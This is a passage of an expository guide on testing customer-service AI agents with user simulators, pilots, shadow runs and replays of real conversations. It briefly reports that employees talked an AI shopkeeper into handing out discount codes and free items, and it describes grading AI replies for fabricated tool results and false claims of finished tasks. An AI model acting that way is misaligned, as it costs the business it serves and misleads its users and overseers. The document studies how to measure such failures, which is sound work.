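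The agent had asked about plural "items", but the simulator mentioned only one of the two. If it had mentioned both, the agent would probably have exchanged them together and passed. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know the shop's rules either, so the test is fair. But the failure rate in real use would depend on how often customers split their requests, and a simulator's behavior is weak evidence of that.

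### 451 people on the same 165 tasks

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. Each participant read a task's instruction, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 until they thought the task was over, and filled in a survey. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

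They combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

- D1 compares style, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- D2 compares how much information the customer gives, and how early.
- D3 compares questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- D4 compares signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
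- ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty.
- Eval compares the ratings that simulators and people gave in the survey.

D1 to D4 are averages of scores based on simple counts. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48.

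The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Comparing the groups of people with each other gave 92.7, which is about the highest score a simulator could be expected to reach. DeepSeek-V3.1 was close to people on D4 (87.6 against 93.5) but far from them on style (45.1 against 87.4).

More capable models were generally no better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Today's leading models came out after the study and may do better, but the shop shouldn't assume so.

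The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A shop that relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations but get about 36. The typical gap is smaller, since 77.8% is the highest of many results.

A simulator can also produce roughly the right success rates without writing like a customer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an overall index of only 60.3, but its ECE was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. ECE matters more than the overall index if the shop wants a pass rate, while D1 matters more if it wants to know how the agent handles curt messages.

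### How the simulators' messages differed

Simulated customers differed most from real people in brevity and politeness. The table lists some of the clearest contrasts Zhou and colleagues report, so it shows how far individual simulators can be from people, not the average difference.

| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
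| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that express doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The agent's first attempt to find the participant's account failed, and later the participant couldn't identify the order. The participant's conversation took eight customer messages, and GPT-4o's took three.

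Participants and simulated customers also reacted differently to mistakes. When the agent looked up the wrong reservation in an airline task, the participant answered "Wrong reservation" twice. The simulator apologised, asked for help finding the right one and moved on to another request.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" because they give complete information, stay patient and help the agent recover. The success rates support this overall, but the evidence about errors is weaker. D4 counts words such as "useless" or "instead" in all of a customer's messages, not just those that follow an agent's mistake. Simulators also don't all differ from people in the same direction. GPT-4o changed its approach more often than people did, but on a set of 50 tasks GPT-5-mini did so less often, in 8% of messages compared with 12% for people.

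These differences are easy to miss when reading conversations one at a time. For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with experience in service jobs rated simulated complaints 4.12 out of 5 for realism on average. A single polite customer is plausible. The problem appears only across many messages, when half are polite and almost none are short, and raters need figures from real people to recognize it.

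### An attempt to fix the simulator by prompting

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix these differences by describing them to a GPT-5-mini simulator on 50 tasks. Their prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
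| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| ECE (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and spread its information out more, as intended. But it expressed twice as much doubt as people, and it showed less emotion even though the researchers had asked for frustration. Success rates with the simulator also moved further from those with people. Zhou and colleagues tested one prompt on one small model, and they don't conclude that prompting can't work. *SimulatorArena* (2025) had more success with profiles that describe a user's background and writing style. In mathematics tutoring, profiles raised the correlation between simulators' and people's ratings of assistants from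 0.61 to 0.77. The shop has no customers to describe yet, so it would have to invent the profiles, and it couldn't tell whether they had made the simulator better or worse.

### When participants disagreed with the automatic grader

The 63.6% success rate comes from τ-bench's automatic check, and the participants often disagreed with it. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed.

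Both the customers' reports and the check can be wrong. Customers can't see the database, so if an agent refunded Dana's lamp as well as her kettle, she might well report excellent service. The check inherits the errors in τ-bench's answer keys and fails any valid solution that the keys don't include. It also gives the same score to a completed request and a correct refusal. The check passed 81% of the conversations in which participants said that policy had blocked their request and the agent had explained this clearly.

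Participants also rated the agent on qualities such as efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use it again. These ratings were almost the same for conversations that passed and conversations that failed. The shop therefore needs both the database check, to find out whether the right amount went to the right card, and people's ratings of how the conversation felt. A model is a poor substitute for those people, since GPT-5.1 overrated the agent overall by 18% of the scale and overrated how human it seemed by 55% of the scale.

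### Different simulators and different English speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking in between. Each figure averages three runs, which typically varied by a few points, so chance could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. If the shop upgraded its simulator and its agent together, it could think the agent had improved when the simulated customer had only become easier to serve.

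The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in 18 of the retail tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants. The rate was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was wider, with rates of 52.1% for the White speakers and 33.4% for the Black speakers, although there were only 22 Black speakers in this age group. Success rates with young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

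The study doesn't show what caused the gap between the two US groups. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, and the researchers didn't test whether the wording of the messages made the agent fail. The agent chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39.0% of conversations with the second group, compared with 25.2% with the first. A shop could have the same problem and miss it if every simulated customer in its test suite writes the same kind of English.

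Specifying where the simulated customer comes from is an unreliable solution. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a typical local name and a city, its success rates moved closer to those of Indian participants but further from those of Kenyan participants.

### Why the two studies report different success rates with people

Zhou and colleagues report a 63.6% success rate with people, and Seshadri and colleagues report 45.2% with US participants. These figures are compatible because the studies differed in at least three ways.

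The agents were different. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

The tasks also differed. Zhou and colleagues used all of τ-bench, while Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks, balanced between easy and hard. They had run all 115 retail tasks five times each with a simulated customer, and picked three tasks for each possible number of passes, from none to five. The average pass rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks is therefore 50.0%, which is the figure to compare with 45.2%. The 67.0% to 75.9% range comes from all 115 tasks. On the same 18 tasks, simulation overestimated the pass rate by about five points for US participants as a whole, and was about right on average for speakers of Standard American English.

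The participants also differed. Seshadri and colleagues deliberately recruited similar numbers of speakers of the two dialects, while Zhou and colleagues drew on a general pool. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person had played the role well enough. In a check on 51 conversations, this filter rejected 15, including six that a researcher considered acceptable. It probably removed some people who misread the instruction or gave up early, whose tasks may be more likely to fail. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of them.

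The size of each effect is unknown, since neither study repeated the other's conditions.

### Do simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation underestimates the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. The agent failed the three hardest tasks in all five simulated runs, but it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations about them with US participants. On tasks that it had passed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

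Part of the first result is to be expected, because the researchers used the same five runs to label a task as hard and to report its simulated success rate. Suppose the agent would pass a certain task 20% of the time in the long run. It has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ = 0.33), which would give the task a simulated success rate of 0%. Five new runs with the same simulator would probably have a higher success rate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects tasks that the agent passed five times, since their success rate can only stay the same or fall in new runs.

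A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. If every long-run success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, then after c passes in five runs the best estimate of the rate is (c + 1)/7. For the hardest tasks, that gives 14% instead of 0, so regression would explain almost half of the gap to 30.8%. For the tasks with three passes, it gives 57% instead of 60%, leaving nearly all of the gap to 39.0%. So the evidence is stronger that simulators are too optimistic about moderately difficult tasks than that they are too pessimistic about the hardest ones. With only three tasks at each level, though, both results could depend on the particular tasks chosen.

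Another result from the same study fits this explanation. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite words sparingly and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven moved to a different difficulty level, about as many as would move by chance alone under the same assumption as before. The researchers instead took the changes as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt.

Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rate with another avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all their simulators, which is much less noisy than five runs. The shop should take similar care if it reruns the cases its agent failed last week after making a change, because some will pass whether or not the change helped.

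### Checking whether the simulator follows its instructions

A test can also go wrong because the simulator doesn't play the customer it was given. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often this happens with seven simulators on 375 retail, airline, telecom and banking tasks from τ-bench and its successors. The agent was always GPT-5.5.

For each task, a language model wrote a few checks based on the customer's private instruction, and a second model reviewed them. A typical check is that the customer doesn't give a phone number before the agent asks for it. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated customer passes every applicable check. It ranged from 60% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

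The same agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which simulator played the customer. On retail tasks, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each simulator ran each task only once, so these figures are somewhat noisy, but differences this large are unlikely to be mostly due to chance.

The agent's score doesn't reveal most of the simulators' mistakes. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken at least one of its own rules. The agent's success rate fell by about 52 points when a simulator abandoned or changed the customer's goal, but by only about four when it gave information too early, which was the most common mistake. For example, one simulated telecom customer gave a name and phone number in the opening message. In successful conversations with this mistake, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so these trials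 tested less of its ability to find things out.

The shop can write checks like these for Dana. She should mention the new debit card only when the conversation turns to where the money will go, and she should accept the original card if the agent explains the rule. A program can find some violations, such as a postcode in the first message, and a model or a person can look for the rest, though the model will miss some. In the telecom tasks, where simulators also have to operate a phone, Jain and Sandhu found 54 conversations in which the simulator had skipped a required action. In 23 of those, the model that graded the simulators had marked every check as passed.

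Jain and Sandhu acknowledge that a high User Fidelity Score doesn't make a simulator realistic. People forget details, misread questions and type the wrong order number, but a simulator that follows its instruction closely does none of this unless the instruction includes it. The score is useful for finding trials in which the agent faced a different task from the one the staff wrote, but it doesn't measure whether real customers would behave the way Dana is written.

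### Models trained to imitate users

Some researchers train models specifically to write like users, because chat models learn to be helpful, clear and thorough, and few customers write that way. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, UserLM-8B, on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, it learned to predict the user's next message, or that the user would stop. Its opening messages were about as varied as real ones, while GPT-4o's were noticeably more repetitive. When UserLM-8B played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

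Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but an assistant can also score lower because its user is confusing or strays from the task. In τ-bench, UserLM-8B had a USI of 62.0, below most of the general-purpose simulators, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Three other models trained to imitate people also scored below the best general-purpose ones. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

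*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that trained user models are useful for improving assistants. The researchers trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the copy trained with a model of real users' messages to the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. They preferred the copy trained with an ordinary chat model playing the user in only 51%, which is no better than chance. This second copy had improved with the simulated user it was trained with, but it did much worse with the model of real users. The first copy did well with both.

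The refund agent can overfit in a similar way without any training. If the staff rewrite its instructions until simulated customers are happy, they are partly adapting it to one simulator. Testing the final version with a different kind of simulator would help reveal the overfitting.

*MIMESIS* (2026) combines training on human conversations with 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it as the simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in that role, under all nine simulators used for testing. Those simulators were also language models, so the result is still not a comparison with people.

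### The people were playing roles too

The participants in both τ-bench studies were playing customers, with no broken air purifier and no money of their own at stake. They read their goal on a screen, and some may have typed short messages to finish a paid task quickly. Seshadri and colleagues also gave participants their first message. People with a real problem might explain more, get angrier or care more about which card gets the money.

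They also couldn't decide that a refund wasn't worth the trouble. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied customers who could leave, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator each real conversation up to a certain message and had it write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real message and the simulated one.

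The simulator was nearly right about parents who eventually paid, but it made those who didn't pay seem too interested. Of the real messages from parents who didn't pay, 25.1% showed resistance and 21.9% showed interest in considering the offer, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% of the simulated messages. Where one parent wrote "Busy", the simulator asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested corrected the average but made the parents who did pay seem too reluctant.

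Chen's results come from a single service and rely on a model's classifications. A customer seeking a refund also has a stronger reason to stay than someone listening to a sales pitch. But some refund customers will leave when the agent asks its third question, while the simulated customer in τ-bench is supposed to continue until its goal is met. The pass rate therefore doesn't account for customers who would have given up.

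### How the shop can use simulators

Simulators remain the only affordable way to run hundreds of conversations after every change to the agent. One simulator is enough for regression tests, as long as the shop keeps the simulator's model and prompt fixed. If the staff replace the simulator, they should run the old agent with the new simulator before comparing any scores.

To choose between two agents, the shop should use several simulators, preferably from different developers, including one trained on real users' messages if it can follow the instructions. If agent A wins with all of them, the result doesn't depend on one model's habits. If the winner changes, the staff can read the conversations to find out which simulator behaviour affects the result. For example, B may do better when the customer gives one fact at a time. The staff should also decide in advance which simulator mistakes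 make a trial invalid and apply the same rule to both agents. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse failures only by the agent they prefer.

Simulators can agree with each other and still differ from real people, since they may all be too polite. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that people do a smaller set of the same tasks, including easy and hard ones from every area, to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

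The shop could pick 20 of its 66 generated cases, sampling at random within each kind of request, and have three people who don't know the refund policy do each one. Participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues needed about ten minutes per task, so this would take around ten hours in total. If the agent passes 85% of all the simulated trials and 84% of those on the 20 chosen cases, but only 70% with people, then the simulated trials overstate the pass rate on those cases by 14 points. Subtracting 14 points lowers the estimate for the whole suite from 85% to 71%. Arawjo recommends the same correction for a model that grades too generously.

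The corrected figure is imprecise. If results vary between cases as much as they did in ClawsBench, the 60 conversations carry about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the 70% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. That is precise enough to detect that simulated customers are far too easy, but not to correct a pass rate to within a few points. The correction also accounts only for how people write and react, because the staff still chose the requests.

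## The first real users: internal releases and pilots

The people who tested τ-bench's agents were playing customers and had none of their own money at stake. To see how real customers behave, the shop has to let some of them use the agent before it knows whether the agent can work alone.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how companies handle this. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users, and they also ran a survey. Of the 306 responses, 86 described an agent in full use or in a pilot, which the study defines as a release to a controlled group of users. Its main figures describe different groups:

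| Finding | Group |
|---|---|
| 74% use human evaluation; 52% use a language model as a grader | 31 survey respondents, who could choose several methods |
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person steps in | 60 survey respondents |
| 52% of agents mainly serve the company's own employees; 40% serve outside customers | 67 survey respondents |
| 75% have no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct answers | The 20 interviewed teams |

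According to the paper's summary, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the question covered only which methods people used. The teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

Pan and colleagues report that companies deliberately keep agents internal because mistakes do less harm there and a colleague can take over. But 15 of the 20 interviewed teams served outside companies, so employees aren't usually the first users.

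The researchers found participants at events about agents and through professional networks, and they studied only agents that had reached users. Because failed projects are missing, the results can't show whether teams without a benchmark did worse. Agents have also improved since 2025, so the ten-step figure may be out of date.

### How the interviewed teams built their first test sets

Five of the 20 teams had built a benchmark. One started from nothing and worked with experts in its field to write down the correct answers. The other four assembled theirs from past test cases, system logs, proposed code changes and support tickets.

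One team reported spending months on its first 40 or so examples and another six months reaching about 100. Each example had an environment, a problem and a solution, much like the shop's starting situation, request and criterion of success. The shop's eight variations on Dana's order took far less time.

The teams with benchmarks worked in fields as different as human resources, cloud infrastructure and business analytics, yet they followed nearly the same steps. They wrote a first set of questions and answers, collected users' conversations and feedback, and then had experts review these and add to the set. Some teams also had a model score every answer in live use and sent the doubtful ones to a person. People still checked a fixed share of the answers the model was confident about, such as 5%, to find any it had wrongly approved.

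Some teams had good reasons not to build a benchmark. A company that makes voice agents adapts each one to a client's tools, products and way of speaking. A shared test set would cover the core features, which are easy to test anyway, and miss most of the engineering work.

### Employees and invited customers

Before the shop opens, its staff can order a kettle on the real website and ask for their money back. This takes little effort, but employees are unusual customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Employees immediately tried to make it misbehave. They talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. These traces are good evidence of what a persistent customer can obtain, but not much help in estimating how many customers would try.

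Employees who know the refund policy tend to make the agent's job too easy, as they do when they write test requests. Warehouse workers who have never read the policy would be better testers.

In a pilot, the shop invites a limited group of customers to use the agent. They have real orders and don't know the rules, but they are volunteers. People who enjoy trying new software are probably more patient than average, and a customer furious about a leaking kettle may well ask for a human instead. A pilot also needs many customers. If one order in twenty leads to a refund request, the shop needs about 1,000 pilot orders to collect 50 refund conversations.

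### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the agent proposes each action and a person decides what to do. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe one at the company T-Tech in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. They first recorded how support staff worked and trained a model to predict the next action. The model then suggested actions to the staff, who accepted or corrected them. It could take harmless steps by itself, such as opening a screen, but it needed approval to message a customer or end a conversation. Staff accepted 87% of its suggested clicks but only 51% of its suggested messages.

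A rejection doesn't always mean the agent was wrong. Borovkov and colleagues sorted 9,370 rejections from four days into seven groups, had people read 100 from each, and used those samples to estimate the causes across the full set. About 43% were model errors, but in 37% the suggestion was acceptable and the employee wanted something different, such as a softer tone or an optional extra check. Another 7% came from limits of the system, such as a photo the model couldn't see.

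An employee in a hurry may also accept a bad suggestion. Suppose the refund agent proposes 300 actions and the staff reject 45. On review, 17 of the rejected actions turn out to be fine and 28 wrong. The owner then rereads 51 of the 255 accepted actions, chosen at random, and finds one error, which suggests about five among all 255. Adding these to the 28 gives an estimated 33 errors in 300 actions, or 11%, compared with a rejection rate of 15%. The estimate is rough, because one error in 51 is compatible with anything from one to 26 errors among the accepted actions.

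*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a system that shows support staff two possible replies. The staff record which is better, whether they used it and what information was missing.

Close supervision also hides how errors build up. When an employee at T-Tech rejects an action, nobody sees what the model would have done next. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, an employee corrects the mistake before the agent can mislead Dana. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps. Staff would accept nearly every step, but without them only 66% (0.95⁸) of eight-step conversations would be free of errors.

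For the same reason, the shop should count failures in what the agent proposed, not in what the customer received. If the agent proposes six wrong refunds in 100 and the staff stop five, customers see a 1% failure rate, which would rise to 6% once the staff stopped checking.

### Gradual release

A gradual release gives the agent a small share of real conversations and increases the share if the results are good. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the financial company Nubank did this with an agent that answers questions about undelivered bank cards. The first version could only search help articles and transfer customers to a human. Later versions could track a delivery and then order a replacement card. Each version started with 1% of traffic.

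If the shop assigns customers to the agent at random, a gradual release doesn't rely on volunteers as a pilot does. But a small shop has far less traffic than Nubank, which has more than 100 million users. If the shop gets 30 refund requests a day and sends 1% of them to the agent, it would need 997 days to collect the 299 conversations that could support a claim of less than one failure in a hundred. At 20%, it would need 50 days. A small shop can limit its risk better by capping the amount the agent may refund than by copying Nubank's percentage.

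Gupta and colleagues also compared their offline tests with results in use. The two versions that reduced test failures the most, by 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in customer satisfaction, while a version that barely improved in the tests raised satisfaction only slightly. This is encouraging evidence for using a test suite to choose between versions, but it comes from about ten versions, and the team had already used the tests to discard unpromising ones. It doesn't show that a test can predict the failure rate in use.

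Satisfaction can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can raise it by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers to humans. The shop should therefore keep the conversations the agent handed over and review them with the rest.

### Consent and private details

Before collecting any traces, the shop should decide what it may do with them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes health details, for example when a customer explains why she couldn't return a parcel in time.

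The shop can tell customers in the chat window that an AI system is answering and that staff will read the conversation, and ask separately for permission to keep the conversation as a test. Someone waiting for a refund may feel unable to refuse, so the shop should make clear that the refund doesn't depend on the answer. Employees may feel similar pressure when their employer asks. The shop should count refusals by kind of request, because the remaining traces may underrepresent the most personal requests.

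On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar rank real conversations that the team has permission to read as the best option. The next best is to have people who already see the data review it as part of their work, and the third is to edit the traces so that others can see them. At the shop, the refund staff could read the originals and give the developer an edited copy. Nubank masks identifying and financial details, limits who can see the conversations and for how long, and contractually forbids its model suppliers from training on the data.

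Masking can change the task. T-Tech replaces names with labels that include a different letter for each person in a conversation. This matters for the man who wants a refund on his mother's order, because if both names became the same label, he would appear to be the buyer. T-Tech also deletes images and attachments. If the shop does this, it should leave a note that the customer sent a photo of the crack, or the test will lose the detail that made the request difficult. Automatic tools miss some personal details, so a person should check the edited copy.

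### Reading the first 300 traces

Suppose the shop has opened, and six weeks of shadow running have produced 300 traces. The staff set aside 60 at random without reading them. The owner reads 60 of the remaining traces, chosen at random, and 40 more that look troublesome because they are unusually long, led to a complaint or contain a rejected action.

Husain and Shankar recommend always including some random traces, because every other method misses some failures. Complaints leave out the problems that customers don't report, and a model used to look for likely failures tends to find familiar kinds.

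For each trace, the owner writes down the first thing that went wrong, since later mistakes often follow from it. The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tool. The owner then groups similar notes and counts them, and keeps reading until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure. The invented results might be:

| First failure | 60 random traces | 40 chosen traces | Response |
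|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a date for the money | 5 | 6 | Forbid it in the instructions; search replies for dates |
| Insists on an order number when name and postcode would do | 4 | 3 | Reword the instructions |
| Tells a customer to return an item she has already sent | 3 | 5 | Decide on a rule; add cases |
| Ignores a photo of the damage | 2 | 4 | Transfer to a human; add a case |
| Selects the wrong item | 0 | 2 | Add both to the suite |

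Only the random traces can be used to estimate how common a failure is. A failure found in three of the 60 has an estimated rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 14%. The wrong-item failure appeared in none of them, but its true rate could still be almost 5%.

Husain and Shankar suggest correcting the instructions first and building automatic graders only for the failures that persist. They recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure that a model will judge, far more than the shop has. Nubank had three analysts label each conversation and explain their decisions, then used the majority label. Gupta and colleagues say that a few hundred labels are enough for one grader. However, they had only 90 for one of theirs and kept 30% of them, about 27 conversations, for the final test. The grader scored 89% on that test, but with so few conversations, its true accuracy could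 plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 96%.

### Turning traces into cases and correcting the suite

One customer in the shadow run wrote "posted the kettle back monday, wheres my refund". The agent proposed telling her to return the kettle, and an employee blocked the reply. The staff turn her message into a test case as they would an old support ticket, but if the shop saves a copy of the order database at the start of every conversation, they won't have to reconstruct it.

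The policy doesn't cover her situation. The owner decides that the agent should pay once the warehouse has recorded the parcel, and until then should explain the wait. This gives two test cases, one with the parcel recorded and one without. It also shows that the order database has nowhere to record a returned parcel, which the staff must fix before any agent could pass.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that handles such discoveries cautiously. Its traces go into a queue for human review and into sets of conversations to rerun, but they never directly change the agent's instructions, so the team can check and undo each change.

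The old suite also needs correcting. In 12 of the 66 generated cases (18%), the customer had already sent the item back, but this was true of only 5% of the random traces. The shop should keep all 12 because the agent handles these requests badly, but give each about a quarter of its former weight (5/18) when estimating an overall pass rate. The staff can also now compare the generated messages with real ones and rewrite the generated ones that are too long or too polite.

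Some cases will prove unnecessary. Husain and Shankar advise running tests that always pass less often, or retiring them, starting with the expensive ones. The impostor case should stay even if no impostor appeared in six weeks, since a single successful impostor could be costly. Scores from the changed suite aren't comparable with earlier ones, so the shop has to run the previous agent on the new suite to compare it with the current one.

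Once the staff have finished revising the agent, they can turn the 60 unread traces into test cases and have a simulator play the customers. Nobody will have adjusted the agent to these requests. If it passes all 60, its failure rate on requests like those of the first six weeks is probably below 5%, provided the simulated customers are about as difficult as the real ones.

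## Replaying real ChatGPT conversations with a new model

Suppose the refund agent has been answering customers for six months, and the owner wants to replace its model with a newer one. The shop now has thousands of real conversations, but the old model wrote the replies in all of them. The staff can cut each conversation off after one of the customer's messages, give the new model everything up to that point, called a conversation prefix, and see how it replies. OpenAI does the same with ChatGPT conversations before it releases a new model, and calls the method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI explain the method and compare its forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

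### From old conversations to a forecast

Each forecast takes five steps:

1. Sample the prefixes. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Generate the replies. The new model answers each prefix once, in a system that resembles the real product.
3. Audit the replies. An automated audit searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
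4. Estimate the rates. The researchers add anything important from the audit to their list, fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a model count the cases.
5. Check the estimates. After the release, the same graders count the same misbehaviours in the new model's real conversations.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X answering prefixes from model Y. They forecast that the rate of a misbehaviour once X is in use, r(X), will equal its rate in the simulated replies, r(X → Y). If the graders find 12 cases of harassment in 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. Nobody has to guess what users will ask, because a random sample of prefixes contains each kind of request about as often as it came up in real use. Long conversations supply more prefixes than short ones, so the rates are per reply, not per user.

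The new model writes only one reply to each prefix, since nobody knows what the user would have said next. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That may not hold for a refund agent, whose mistakes can build up over eight steps. Later prefixes also contain the old agent's work, so if the old agent has already asked Dana for her postcode, a replay from that point can't show whether the new agent would have asked.

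### Four models and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The conversations ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. With four successive models, the researchers could make three forecasts, each using the previous model's conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations but did not use all of them as prefixes. About 700,000 came from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, and the researchers used these mainly to check the forecast for that model.

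The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI staff, large business accounts, API use, and any conversation with a file attached. The forecasts therefore cover ordinary text conversations in ChatGPT and provide little evidence about other uses.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others concern honesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation. For the honesty categories, it could also read the model's private reasoning, which some of the definitions require. A false statement counts as a "fabricated fact" only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it wasn't true.

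The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumes that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts exist for only nine of the categories, all of which are types of disallowed content.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the two simpler forecasts, which made both forecasts stronger.

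The results for GPT-5.4 depend on which version we look at. Each p-value below is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the alternative:

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, with the improved simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

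The only forecasts that OpenAI made entirely before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that even the final 0.047 is not a confirmed result because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Will a misbehaviour become more or less common?

The method did better at predicting the direction of change. Across the three releases, a category with challenging prompts became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

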